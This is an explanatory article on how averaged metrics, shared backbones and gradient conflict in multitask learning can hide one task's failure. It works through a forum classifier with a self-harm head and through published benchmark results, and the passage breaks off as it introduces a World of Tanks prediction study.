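# Can shared representations in multitask models hide the failure of one task?

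## What multitask models share, and what it means to hide a failure

In multitask learning, one machine learning model learns to do several tasks at once. The model turns each input into a shared representation, a long list of numbers, and a small separate part for each task turns that list into an answer. Researchers have built such models to recognise facial expressions, predict the properties of metal alloys, rank pneumonia patients by their risk of dying and moderate online text. Sharing the representation saves labelled data and computing time. It also ties the tasks together, which raises the question of whether one task can fail while the model as a whole, or another task, still appears to work.

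An online forum might run a text classifier on every message. The classifier has three outputs: whether the message is toxic, whether the writer seems to be at risk of self-harm, and what the message is about (sport, health, politics and so on). The forum's operator cares most about self-harm, so that is the *primary task*. Toxicity and topic are *auxiliary tasks*, which are added to help train, support or monitor the primary one.

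*LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a real moderation classifier with a similar design. It passes text through a pre-trained model whose weights stay fixed, then feeds the result into a small network with one output for each of six risk categories and a seventh that only separates safe from unsafe. The classifier has 0.85 million parameters and takes up 3.2 megabytes.

### One backbone, several heads

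In a multitask model, all the tasks use the output of a common set of layers, called the *shared backbone*. Given a message *x*, the backbone computes a representation *h* = *g*(*x*; θ), where θ is the backbone's weights. Each task then has a *head*, a small function with its own weights, that turns *h* into that task's answer. In the forum's classifier, all three heads receive the same *h*. If the backbone fails to encode something about a message, no head can recover it.

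This design is usually called hard parameter sharing, and *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* (2026) describes it as the most widespread form of multitask learning. The alternative, soft sharing, gives every task its own network and adds a penalty that keeps the networks' weights similar.

Training needs a single number to minimise. Each task has a *loss*, which measures how wrong its answers are on the training data, and the joint loss adds them up:

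L = L_primary + λ·L_auxiliary

The weight λ sets how much the auxiliary tasks count. At λ = 0, the model learns only the primary task. With two auxiliary tasks, L_auxiliary is the sum or weighted sum of their losses.

Training then adjusts every weight in small steps that lower L. The losses of all tasks move the backbone, whereas each head moves only with its own task's loss, as *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) spells out for its models. So the self-harm head has private weights, but the representation it works from also changes to suit toxicity and topic. (Where the tasks push the backbone's weights in opposing directions, specialists speak of gradient conflict.)

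Because the losses are summed, the total can fall while one task gets worse. Suppose λ = 1, and over some stretch of training the self-harm loss rises from 0.30 to 0.40 while the auxiliary loss falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The total falls from 0.90 to 0.85, even though the model has become worse at the one task the operator cares about.

### Why anyone shares

The classic account is Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997). It defines the method as a way to improve generalization, meaning performance on new data, by using the information in the training signals of related tasks. The method does this by "training tasks in parallel while using a shared representation". Caruana's networks were tiny by present standards, often with one hidden layer, but they had the same layout as the one described above.

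In one of Caruana's examples, a database of 14,199 pneumonia patients held 35 laboratory results that doctors usually obtain only after admission, so a model that helps decide whether to admit someone can't take them as inputs. Caruana instead trained a network to predict these results as extra outputs alongside risk, and ignored those outputs after training. The network made roughly 5–10% fewer errors in picking out low-risk patients than one trained on risk alone, though the difference was statistically significant at only three of the five cut-offs he tried. To check that the improvement came from the information in the extra tasks, he shuffled their labels among the patients in the training set, and the improvement disappeared.

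If two tasks need the same feature and their labels carry independent noise, training on both averages some of the noise away. A feature may also be hard to learn from one task but easy to learn from another, and training on the second makes it available to the first. The forum may have a few hundred labelled self-harm messages and a million topic labels. A backbone that has learned to recognise talk of illness and distress for the topic head has presumably learned some of what the self-harm head needs. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* adds that a representation that has to serve many tasks is less able to fit the quirks of any single dataset.

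Then there is cost. One pass through the backbone serves every head. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) takes this a step further, with a safety classifier that works on the internal representation a language model has already computed in the course of answering a prompt, so that the check adds very little computation. (A small classifier that reads a language model's internal states in this way is an *activation probe*, especially if it is linear.)

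Caruana, however, wrote that the point of training tasks together is for one task to benefit from the others, and explicitly not to reduce the number of models. Where tasks trade off against each other, he advised optimising one at a time and letting the extra tasks degrade. If nobody reads the laboratory-result outputs, their failure does no harm. The forum's operator is in a different position because all three outputs are in use.

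Training tasks together does not always help. *Negative transfer* means that a task does worse when trained with others than when trained alone. Some writers use the term more loosely. *Unprejudiced Training Auxiliary Tasks Makes Primary Better* (2024) applies it whenever improvement on one task brings decline on another, even if both still beat their single-task versions. Negative transfer is hard to predict under either definition, and according to *MTL-MHOL* (2026), there is still no general method for choosing auxiliary tasks without risking it.

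### Averaging, substitution and compensation

A failure is hidden when a model does badly on a task and the measurements people look at don't show it. This can happen in at least three ways, which need different remedies.

**Averaging** is the simplest way to hide a failure, because a mean or total can conceal one bad task. Suppose retraining changes the forum classifier's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 on toxicity, from 0.88 to 0.95 on topic, and from 0.86 to 0.74 on self-harm. The mean is still 0.88, so it doesn't show the drop on self-harm.

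Caruana's results contain a mild case. He trained one network to predict what a robot would sense 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres ahead, and compared it with four separate networks. The shared network's error was about 7% lower on average across the four distances, but 2.7% higher at 1 metre. The difference at 1 metre was not statistically significant, so it may be nothing, but a reader who had only the average would not see it.

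A much larger gap appears in *The Bicameral Model* (Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu, 2026). Its system joins two small language models, whose weights stay fixed, through a trainable link between their internal states, rather than using a shared backbone with heads. A primary model writes the answer, and an auxiliary model operates a calculator. In the best of 890 configurations, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 96.5% on plain arithmetic and from 12.8% to 17.1% on a hard set of word problems, but fell from 49.6% to 39.1% on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. The mean of the three rose by 18 points. Flamant and colleagues report all three results and note that no configuration matched the original model on GSM8K.

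Some benchmarks combine the scores of several tasks into one official score. *A Shared Latent for Partially-Labeled Multi-Task Facial Affect Recognition* (Nguyen, Phan Van and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that adds up the scores of three tasks: recognizing emotional tone on two continuous scales, type of expression, and active facial muscles. The paper reports a combined score of 1.679, which doesn't show how well the model did on any one task, but it bases its conclusions on separate comparisons. Averaging can also hide poor results within a task, because some expressions occur in only a few percent of video frames. The benchmark counters this by giving rare classes the same weight as common ones.

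**Substitution** means taking a good result on one task, or on the shared features, as evidence about another task. The forum's operator has many topic labels but few self-harm labels, so she tests the topic head every week, sees that it does well, and concludes that the backbone works and the self-harm head must work too. This inference has some basis, since a badly damaged backbone would probably hurt both heads. But a backbone can keep all the features that separate sport from politics and still lose those that separate despair from dark humour.

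Flamant and colleagues also trained their paired models on grid puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house, with a logic solver in place of the calculator. One version solved 81.1% of a test suite generated in the style of its training data, but only 10.3% of ZebraLogic, a public benchmark of the same kind of puzzle with differently worded clues. A version trained only on ZebraLogic's style of clue solved 45.3% of ZebraLogic and 8.0% of the generated suite. For both versions, the score on one test would have been a very poor guide to the score on the other. Since both tests measure the same skill, there was, if anything, more reason to infer one result from the other than there is with topic and self-harm.

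Inspecting the features is no more reliable. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), networks under soft sharing were 99.6% similar by the paper's measure, but the remaining differences improved performance on the task with the least data.

**Compensation** occurs when the primary output depends on an auxiliary signal, so the weakness shows only when that signal is absent. Flamant and colleagues encountered this during development. If the auxiliary model failed to call the calculator, the primary model, which had always received a signal at that point in training, would emit blank spaces indefinitely. They fixed this by dropping about 1 in 250 of the calculator calls from the training data, so that the primary model learned to continue with its best estimate. They describe the stall only as the reason for the fix and give no measurements, so it is unclear how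 often it happened.

In the forum's classifier as described, this sort of compensation can't occur at run time because no head takes another's output. Deleting the topic head after training leaves every self-harm score unchanged. *Aux-NAS* (2024) uses this kind of independence deliberately. Its connections run only from the primary branch to the auxiliary one, so engineers can remove the auxiliary branch before use. The forum's classifier would become vulnerable if someone fed the topic head's answer into the self-harm head. It might also become vulnerable more slowly, if later training left out the topic labels and the backbone lost features that only those labels had preserved.

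### Taking the auxiliary task away

The obvious test for compensation is to remove the whole auxiliary task and measure the effect. Researchers tend to call this ablation, as *Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) does. "Auxiliary masking" could also describe the test, but the phrase has no settled definition in the literature, and "masking" alone has several meanings. Nguyen and colleagues use it both for skipping a task's loss on frames that lack its label (only 37% of their training frames have labels for all three tasks) and for switching off the other tasks' losses to train a specialist. In *Synchronizing Task Behavior* (2025), one kind of masking blanks out a task's internal vector. In *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019), a mask restricts which auxiliary classes the model may assign to an example.

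From here on, *auxiliary masking* means removing an auxiliary task's loss, labels, inputs or features to see how well the primary task does without it. Removing the loss or labels before training tests whether the primary task needed the auxiliary task in order to learn, while removing inputs or features from a trained model tests whether the primary output depends on them. The two tests can give different results for the same model.

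*Beyond Discrete Categories* trained a model to place animal sounds on two emotional scales, and adding auxiliary tasks cut the error by 49.4% relative to the baseline. The reduction was 49.1% with gender classification as the only auxiliary task and 48.5% with only emotion classification. The two tasks were largely redundant, so removing just one would have made it look as if that task hardly mattered.

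### Causing a failure and hiding it

Whether sharing causes a task to fail is a separate question from whether it keeps people from seeing the failure. Negative transfer belongs to the first question. If the self-harm head is worse than a stand-alone self-harm model, and the operator compares the two every month, sharing has caused a failure but hasn't hidden it.

A failure can also be hidden without being caused by sharing. If a contractor mislabelled half the self-harm messages, for example, the self-harm head would fail even in a model of its own, but a mean over three tasks could still hide the failure. Averaging the accuracies of three unrelated classifiers would hide it equally well. Substitution is more closely tied to sharing, because the common backbone makes the topic head's performance seem like good evidence about the self-harm head. Sharing can also remedy poor performance. Nguyen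 and colleagues raised their score for facial expressions from 0.403, with a model trained on expressions alone, to 0.446 with a shared latent representation.

Whether a failure is hidden also depends on what someone measures. The robot network's worse result at 1 metre shows up in a table with one column per distance, but not in the mean. The basic precaution is therefore a *per-task check*, which measures one task on its own data and against its own baseline, without averaging it with others.

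A per-task check reveals a failure but doesn't locate it. To locate it, the *refit test* trains a new head on the current backbone. If the new head does well, the backbone contained the information the task needs and the old head was at fault. If the new head also does badly, the backbone may be at fault, although too little training data for the new head could produce a similar result.

### Ten messages and a threshold

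Even a per-task check can miss a failure if it uses the wrong measure. The self-harm head gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the forum flags every message that scores at least 0.5, the *threshold*. Here are ten messages, four of which actually indicate a risk of self-harm. The last two columns show what would happen if every score were halved, or moved halfway towards 1.

| Message | Real risk? | Score | Halved | Halfway to 1 |
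|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| B | yes | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| C | yes | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| D | no | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| E | yes | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| F | no | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| G | no | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| H | no | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| I | no | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| J | no | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

With the original scores, the forum flags messages A to E. The *true-positive rate* is the share of real cases that it flags, here 4 out of 4, or 100%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 1 out of 6, or about 17%. Together, the two rates at the current threshold are the classifier's *operating point*. If the threshold were raised to 0.7, the forum would no longer flag D, which is harmless, but it would also miss E, a real case. The true-positive rate would fall to 75% and the false-positive rate to 0%.

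*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Four real cases and six harmless messages make 24 pairs. The real case has the higher score in every pair except E against D, so the AUROC is 23/24, or about 0.96.

Halving the scores preserves their order, which keeps the AUROC at 0.96. But no message now reaches 0.5, so the forum flags nothing and misses all four people at risk. The classifier has *failed open*, meaning it has become too permissive. Moving every original score halfway towards 1 also preserves the order and the AUROC of 0.96, but the forum then flags all ten messages. In this case the classifier has *failed closed*, meaning it flags too many harmless inputs.

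Caruana's pneumonia model would still have worked after both changes. It ranked patients by risk, and he set the threshold so that a fixed fraction of them, say the 20% at lowest risk, fell below it. If every score halved, resetting the threshold this way would halve it too. The forum's threshold, however, stays at 0.5. If the operator replaces or retrains the backbone and leaves the heads alone (a *backbone update*), the self-harm classifier can catch nobody even though a per-task check gives the same AUROC of 0.96 as before.

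## What theory says about when one task can fail unseen

Ordinary training can make a multitask model worse at one task while its total loss falls, even without bugs or mislabelled data. The algebra of a single training step shows when this happens.

### One step of training

A task's *gradient*, g, lists the slope of its loss with respect to each shared weight, so it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the tasks, G = Σg, and moves the shared weights a short way in the opposite direction:

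θ_new = θ − ηG

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. If the step is small, the loss of task i changes by roughly its slope times the movement:

change in L_i ≈ −η g_i·G

(The dot product g_i·G multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) Summing over all tasks gives the change in the total loss:

change in L ≈ −η G·G = −η‖G‖²

Here ‖G‖ is the length of G. Its square is never negative, so a small enough step lowers the total loss unless G is zero. The same step raises the loss of task i when g_i·G is negative. In *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone*, Hassanpour, Janjua and colleagues (2025) use the same approximation to search for steps that lower every task's loss, not only the average.

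Suppose the forum's backbone had two weights, with g_primary = (1, 0) for self-harm and g_auxiliary = (−2, 1) for the other tasks together. Then the total gradient is G = (−1, 1) and ‖G‖² = 2, so the total loss falls by 2η. The auxiliary loss falls by 3η, because (−2, 1)·(−1, 1) = 3. But (1, 0)·(−1, 1) = −1, so the primary loss rises by η. A chart of the total loss would show a normal decrease.

With two tasks, the primary loss rises when

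−cos φ · ‖g_auxiliary‖ > ‖g_primary‖

where φ is the angle between the gradients. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define gradients as conflicting when cos φ is negative. The inequality is stricter than that. The part of the auxiliary gradient that opposes the primary one must also be longer than the whole primary gradient, and in the example it is 2 against 1.

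Yu and colleagues also think that conflict does no harm by itself. They expect harm when it coincides with a large difference in gradient length and high curvature, meaning that the slopes change quickly along the step. Under high curvature, the straight-line estimate overstates the gain on the dominant task and understates the damage to the other, so the primary loss in the example would rise by more than η.

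One remedy is to give the auxiliary loss a smaller weight λ. In the example, the primary loss falls only if λ is below 0.5 and the auxiliary loss falls only if λ is above 0.4, so both improve only when λ is between 0.4 and 0.5. Yu and colleagues instead change the gradients. When two gradients conflict, their method removes from each the part that opposes the other, which turns (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.4) and (−2, 1) into (0, 1).

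| Update | Primary loss | Auxiliary loss | Unweighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +η | −3η | −2η |
| Auxiliary weight of 0.45 | −0.1η | −0.25η | −0.35η |
| Edited gradients | −0.2η | −η | −1.2η |

Both remedies protect the primary task but reduce the total loss more slowly. Someone who compared the three updates only by total loss would choose the one that damages the primary task.

The same step also adjusts the self-harm head's private weights, which lowers the self-harm loss a little. If that reduction is smaller than η, the primary loss still rises.

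### When the total stops falling

Later training steps may make up for a single bad one, but two tasks can still conflict where training ends. For example, a primary loss of (θ − 1)² and an auxiliary loss of 3(θ + 1)² might both depend on a backbone's single shared weight, θ. At θ = 0, the losses are 1 and 3, for a total of 4. Training moves θ to −0.5, where the total reaches its minimum of 3. The auxiliary loss falls to 0.75, but the primary loss more than doubles, to 2.25.

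At that point the two gradients are −3 and 3. They cancel, so the weight stops moving and the total loss goes flat, although the primary loss could still fall to zero if θ moved to 1. A flat total loss therefore doesn't mean that each task has finished learning. *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for two tasks with gradients g_i and g_j as αg_i + (1 − α)g_j = 0 for some α between 0 and 1. Such a point is *Pareto stationary*, meaning that no small step lowers one task's loss without raising the other's.

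The total loss can be uninformative even when the same weights are best for every task. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella, 2026) analyses a "student" network that learns two tasks from noisy labels generated by a "teacher" network of the same shape. The teacher's weights solve both tasks perfectly, but the label noise and constant learning rate keep the student's weights fluctuating around that solution, which leaves some error on each task.

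For a linear network and a small learning rate, they derive

α·ε_main + β·ε_aux = ε₀(α² + β²)

where ε_main and ε_aux are the errors on new data, α and β are the weights of the two losses, and ε₀ is the error of a network trained on the main task alone. The correlation ρ between the tasks affects both errors on the left but doesn't appear on the right. With α = 1 and β = 2, the weighted total is always 5ε₀. If the tasks are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the main error is ε₀, exactly what separate training would give. If they are identical (ρ = 1), the main error is 1.67ε₀.

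An auxiliary task identical to the main task harms it when weighted heavily, because the copy acts like a higher learning rate and makes the jitter worse. At the best weight, β ≈ 0.41, an identical auxiliary task instead cuts the main task's error by about 17%. Milanesio and colleagues find that the relation holds approximately for the two nonlinear networks they simulated, though their theory covers only training runs that end close to the teacher's weights.

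### The width of the backbone

In the example with one shared weight, the tasks had to share a single number. A second weight would have let each task have its own. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, formalize this intuition in a theorem about *capacity*, by which they mean the shared module's width, or how many numbers it outputs.

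In their linear model, the backbone turns an input into r numbers, and each head takes a weighted sum of them. A task trained alone needs only one direction, θ_i, which gives the weight of each input feature. If there are k tasks and r is at least k, the backbone can store all k directions, and each head can use its own. Every task then gets the same solution as it would alone, so the tasks neither harm nor help each other. A task with few labels overfits as much as it would alone. In this model, auxiliary tasks can therefore help only if the backbone is narrow enough to force some sharing, which also makes harm possible.

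Wu, Zhang and Ré illustrate the harm with k tasks whose solutions are perpendicular to one another. Each task reaches zero error when trained alone, and has an error of 1 if the shared module ignores it completely. The best shared module of width r leaves a total error of k − r, so three tasks sharing a module of width 2 have a total error of at least 1.

The total doesn't determine how that error is divided among the tasks. The joint loss is the same whether each task has an error of 1/3 or two tasks have no error and the third has an error of 1. Unequal weights break this tie. If two tasks have a weight of 1 and self-harm has a weight of 0.9, the joint loss is lowest when all the error falls on self-harm.

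Something close to this happens in a small nonlinear network. In *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of two-class tasks on a shared layer of 1 to 20 neurons, with 100 random seeds for each width. With one neuron, the two heads reached average training accuracies of 0.97 and 0.52 in one pair, and 0.52 and 0.98 in another. Chance is about 0.5, so one head in each of these pairs had learned almost nothing, even though the pair's mean accuracy was about 0.75. The weaker heads reached 0.74 with two neurons and about 0.95 with three. With seven or more neurons, every head reached 1.00.

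A third pair averaged 0.72 and 0.78 with one neuron, and each head had a standard deviation of 0.25. This is what one would expect if the random seed determined which head worked.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues also propose a statistic for detecting such interference, adapted from Bell's theorem in physics. They take two tasks from each of two families and train a separate model on each of the four cross-family pairs. For each pair, E is the average of a score that is +1 when both heads are right or both are wrong, and −1 when only one is right. They compute S = E₁₁ + E₁₂ + E₂₁ − E₂₂. If each head is right on the same inputs whichever task it is trained with, S must lie between −2 and 2. At a width of three neurons, S averaged 2.31, which suggests that the partners had changed each other's answers.

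With one neuron, however, S was −0.02, well within the bounds, even though some heads did no better than chance at that width. The paper therefore advises interpreting S only once the tasks do better than chance. This requires checking each task's accuracy first, which already exposes the worst failures.

Wu, Zhang and Ré tested the effect of width on six text-classification tasks that shared an LSTM, a type of network that processes text word by word. The shared model did best at a width of 100, while the best widths for six separate models added up to 1,205. Mean accuracy rose from 82.6% with separate models to 85.1% with the shared one, but accuracy on TREC, which sorts questions by type, fell from 85.7% to 78.7%. The other five tasks concern opinions, sentiment or subjectivity, so TREC was arguably the least like the others.

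Comparing the backbone's width with the number of heads is still not a usable test for the forum's classifier, because the theorem assumes that a task needs only one direction. A real backbone may output hundreds of numbers, and recognising a risk of self-harm may require many of them.

### Similar tasks with different data

Two tasks can have almost the same solution and still interfere because their data differ. Wu, Zhang and Ré demonstrate this with a target task and two partner tasks. Both partners have the same true solution, which is nearly parallel to the target's (cosine about 0.96). The first partner's inputs vary along the same directions as the target's, while the second partner's inputs vary mostly along other directions.

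The first partner improved the target, but the second made the target worse when its own dataset was small and began to help only as that dataset grew. A small dataset determines the shared solution mainly along the directions in which its own inputs vary most, which leaves errors in the directions that matter to the target. The forum's operator could face the same problem with a topic dataset of news articles, even if topic and self-harm depend on much the same features.

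More data can also turn a helpful partner into a harmful one. Liu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning*, derive an exact condition for linear regression in the extreme case where all tasks use one set of weights and have no heads of their own. Take one auxiliary task with the same weight and label noise as the main one. Let D² measure how far apart their true solutions are, and let V be the error that a model trained on the main task alone makes because its data are finite. That error is

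V = σ²d/(N − d − 1)

for N examples, d features and label noise of variance σ². Training the tasks together changes it to V/2 + D²/4. The auxiliary task averages away half of the error due to noise, but it pulls the weights towards a slightly wrong answer. It helps if D² < 2V and harms if D² > 2V.

V shrinks as labels accumulate, and D² doesn't. With σ² = 1, d = 10 and D² = 0.1, the two models compare as follows:

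| Examples | Main task alone | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| 1,011 | 0.010 | 0.030 |

The joint model's error falls by more than half as the data grow, but it is now three times the error of a separate model. To detect this, a per-task check must compare the joint model with a model trained on the primary task alone, because a comparison with last year's joint model would show only improvement. Liu and colleagues point out that evaluations of multitask learning usually rely on an aggregate over tasks, which doesn't show whether each task benefits.

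### Why one healthy head doesn't vouch for another

The failures so far have come from training the tasks together. A different argument applies when a finished model's backbone changes, and it explains why a good result on the topic task is such weak evidence of performance on the self-harm task.

A linear head computes its score as w·h plus a constant, where h is the backbone's output and w is the head's list of weights. If something shifts the features from h to h + δ, the score changes by w·δ and by nothing else. Let w_auxiliary = (1, 0), w_primary = (0, 1) and δ = (0, −2). The auxiliary score changes by (1, 0)·(0, −2) = 0, and the primary score by (0, 1)·(0, −2) = −2. However many messages the operator uses to test the auxiliary head, its scores will be exactly what they were before the shift. (How much harm a change of −2 does to the primary task depends on the threshold.)

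Adding more auxiliary heads doesn't necessarily reveal a failure in the primary task. If a backbone has 768 outputs and two auxiliary heads, each with one list of weights, a shift in any of at least 766 independent directions leaves both auxiliary scores unchanged. At least one of these directions affects the primary score, unless the primary head's weights are a weighted sum of the auxiliary heads' weights. A topic head with 20 classes has 20 lists of weights, which still leaves at least 748 independent directions that don't change its scores. For nonlinear heads, the same reasoning holds for small shifts, with the head's slope at h in place of w.

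Further training on the auxiliary tasks wouldn't repair the damage either, because the gradient of an auxiliary loss with respect to h always points along w_auxiliary. If the operator retrains the backbone without self-harm labels, the loss doesn't penalise drift in directions that only the self-harm head uses.

An auxiliary check can also miss damage in a direction that its head does use, if that direction hardly varies in the auxiliary test data. In *Multi-Task Learning with Covariate-Overlap Regularization*, Sui, Xu and colleagues analyse when two tasks should pool what they have learned. In one of their examples, a feature has an average squared value of 1 in the first task's data and 0.01 in the second's. Changing the feature's weight by 1 changes the first task's predictions by 1 in mean square, but the second's by only 0.01. They warn that pooling the tasks in this case can transfer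 a relationship that "the second task cannot validate". Similarly, if few messages in the toxicity test set express despair, the backbone could lose its feature for despair with little effect on the toxicity results, even if the toxicity head gives that feature a large weight.

### When an auxiliary task works as an alarm

If the heads use overlapping directions, damage to one shows up in the other. If w_auxiliary were (1, 1) and the rest of the example stayed the same, the shift δ = (0, −2) would lower both scores by 2, and the operator could notice the problem from the auxiliary scores alone. This would be useful if self-harm labels were scarce or arrived months late.

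How reliably a change in the auxiliary score signals a change in the primary score depends on the angle between the two heads' weight vectors. For random shifts that are equally likely in every direction, the correlation between the two changes equals the cosine of that angle. At a cosine of 0.9, the auxiliary change accounts for 81% of the variance in the primary change; at 0.1, it accounts for 1%. Even a strongly correlated auxiliary score can miss a failure or give a false alarm. With w_primary = (0, 1) and w_auxiliary = (1, 1), the shift (2, −2) lowers the primary score by 2 without changing the auxiliary score, while the shift (−2, 0) lowers the auxiliary score by 2 without changing the primary score. Severe damage is easier to detect. For example, all heads fail together if the backbone starts to give the same output for every message.

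Extra width reduces interference between tasks in training, but it also makes the other heads' scores less useful for detecting one task's failure afterwards. In a linear model with a width of 1, all the heads use the same direction, so any shift that damages one head also changes every other head's score. But tasks also interfere most at that width. If the backbone is wide enough to give each of k independent tasks its own solution, no head's weights can be a weighted sum of the others', and for every task there is a shift that damages it without changing any other head's score.

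### How often tasks actually conflict

These arguments prove that one task can fail unseen and give conditions under which it will, but they don't show how common those conditions are in real models. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) describes multitask learning as only "weakly conflicting", because conflicts depend on the data and on how training unfolds.

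Measurements of how gradient conflict changes during training are patchy. Yu and colleagues studied the first 100 training iterations of a simulated robot learning to reach and to press a button. The harmful combination of conflicting gradients, gradients of unequal size and high curvature was common until the robot began to learn the second task. In *TRINITY* (2026), a model with three tasks for finding highlights in videos had conflicting gradients early in training, but the cosines between them then settled near zero. *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025) also suggests that models reduce conflict over time.

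If two tasks' gradients cancelled each other at the end of training, as in the example with one shared weight, the cosine between them would be −1. Values near zero are therefore evidence against this kind of conflict, at least for *TRINITY*. That evidence is weaker if the gradients came from small batches, because random noise also pushes the cosine towards zero.

Gradient measurements can also mislead when the tasks have labels for different examples, as they probably would on the forum. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) studied this with SIDER, a dataset in which every task has labels for the same molecules. Gradient similarity there had a correlation of 0.94 with an empirical measure of how the tasks were related. This agreement steadily weakened when the researchers split the molecules so that the tasks shared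 fewer. With no shared molecules, gradient similarity reflects differences between the datasets, not between the tasks.

It is also unclear how much gradient conflict matters for the finished model. Mueller (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, found that more conflict was associated with worse optimisation of the tasks, but that conflict did not predict how well they generalised to new data. The one-step formula describes the training loss, so it can be correct at every step and still poorly predict how many new self-harm messages the classifier will miss.

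The algebra doesn't show how often features shift in directions that the other heads don't use. The number of such directions is weak evidence of how often the primary head fails unseen, because most of them barely affect that head either. In a backbone with 768 outputs, a random shift of length 1 typically changes the score of a head with weights of length 1 by only about 0.04. Serious damage requires a shift that lines up with the primary head's weights. Retraining doesn't move features at random, so only measurements on real backbones can show how often it produces such a shift.

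## What comparisons with single-task models show

To measure negative transfer, researchers train a separate model on each task and compare it with the joint model. The forum's operator would train one network each for self-harm, toxicity and topic, then train the joint model on the same messages. She would test all four models on messages not used in training. Studies usually repeat each run with several random seeds, because training the same model twice seldom produces exactly the same score.

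A comparison with single-task models isolates the effect of sharing only if everything else matches. Minot and Schneider (2025), in *AIM*, tested several joint-training methods on samples of molecules but gave each single-task model the full dataset. On a benchmark of 25 drug-related properties, the joint model trained on the plain sum of losses was on average 117.5% worse than the single-task models when it had 10,000 compounds, 34.7% worse with 100,000 and 19.4% worse with 250,000. Much of the gap at 10,000 therefore comes from the joint model having less data. The joint methods can still be compared with each other, which was the paper's main purpose, but the figures are a poor measure of negative transfer.

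### A mean that can absorb a loss

Most studies summarise the comparison with Δm ("delta m"), the mean relative change against the single-task baselines:

Δm = (100/K) · Σ s_k (J_k − S_k)/S_k

Here K is the number of measures, S_k is the single-task model's score on measure k, and J_k is the joint model's. The sign s_k is +1 if a higher score is better and −1 if a lower one is, so a positive Δm means joint training helped on average. Many papers reverse the signs, but from here on a positive change is always an improvement.

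Suppose joint training changes performance on four tasks by +12%, +6%, +3% and −9%. The average change, Δm, is +3%. If the fourth task is self-harm detection, the forum's operator has a worse self-harm classifier even though Δm indicates an overall improvement.

A loss on one task becomes harder to see in Δm as the number of tasks grows. With 40 tasks, a 40% loss on one of them changes Δm by only one percentage point. Hassanpour and colleagues report a Δm of −0.10 for their method, ConicGrad, on CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. On average, then, the joint model is about as good as 40 separate ones. That average could come from 40 tiny changes, or from a few large losses and many small gains.

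With only a few tasks, Δm is more likely to hide a moderate loss than a very large one. On an error measure, halving the error scores +50 and doubling it scores −100, so a bad enough result outweighs several good ones. On Cityscapes, a two-task benchmark of street scenes, the method MGDA produced an absolute depth error about 2.5 times that of the separate model, and its Δm was −44.

### Surface normals in NYUv2

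NYUv2 is a dataset of 1,449 images of indoor scenes. For each pixel, a model has to name the type of object (segmentation), estimate the distance from the camera (depth) and estimate which way the surface faces (surface normals). Results tables usually contain nine measures: two for segmentation, two for depth and five for normals.

Hassanpour and colleagues compare 14 ways of training a joint model on these tasks and average the results over three seeds. Of these, the table covers the plain sum of the losses and five methods that adjust the weights or gradients to limit conflict between tasks. Each task's figure is the mean relative change across its measures, calculated from the published scores.

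| Method | Segmentation | Depth | Normals | Published Δm, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +2.5% | +18.6% | −18.5% | −5.59 |
| MGDA | −13.2% | +9.1% | −0.8% | −1.38 |
| Nash-MTL | +4.1% | +22.0% | −3.2% | +4.04 |
| FAMO | +1.7% | +20.0% | −1.3% | +4.10 |
| SDMGrad | +4.5% | +23.8% | −2.6% | +4.84 |
| ConicGrad | +1.7% | +21.9% | −0.2% | +5.13 |

Nash-MTL, FAMO and SDMGrad all have a Δm above +4 but are worse than single-task training on all five normals measures. With SDMGrad, the share of pixels whose predicted direction lies within 11.25 degrees of the true one is 28.5%, compared with 30.1% for single-task training. Large gains on depth outweigh these losses in the mean. ConicGrad roughly matches single-task training on normals, with two measures slightly better and three slightly worse.

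For the plain sum, the sign of the average depends on how the tasks are weighted. Five of the nine measures concern normals, so that task gets more than half the weight in Δm, and the result is −5.59. If each task counts equally, the mean is +0.9, and joint training seems to help a little. Neither average shows that one task got 18.5% worse and another got 18.6% better.

Which task suffers also depends on the training method and the dataset. With MGDA, the prediction of surface normals is almost as good as a single-task model's, but segmentation is 13% worse. Depth estimation improves on both of its measures under all 14 methods on NYUv2, but gets worse under all 14 on Cityscapes. So the forum's operator couldn't tell from someone else's results which of her own tasks was at risk.

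### Ten predictions about a tank battle

*Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (Peché, Tsishurou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with more varied tasks. The experiment used data from 2.19 million battles in the online game *World of Tanks* to predict ten things about a vehicle, including whether its team will win, whether it will survive and where it will be up to 90 seconds later. It compared one joint model with ten separate models of the same architecture, trained with the same settings.

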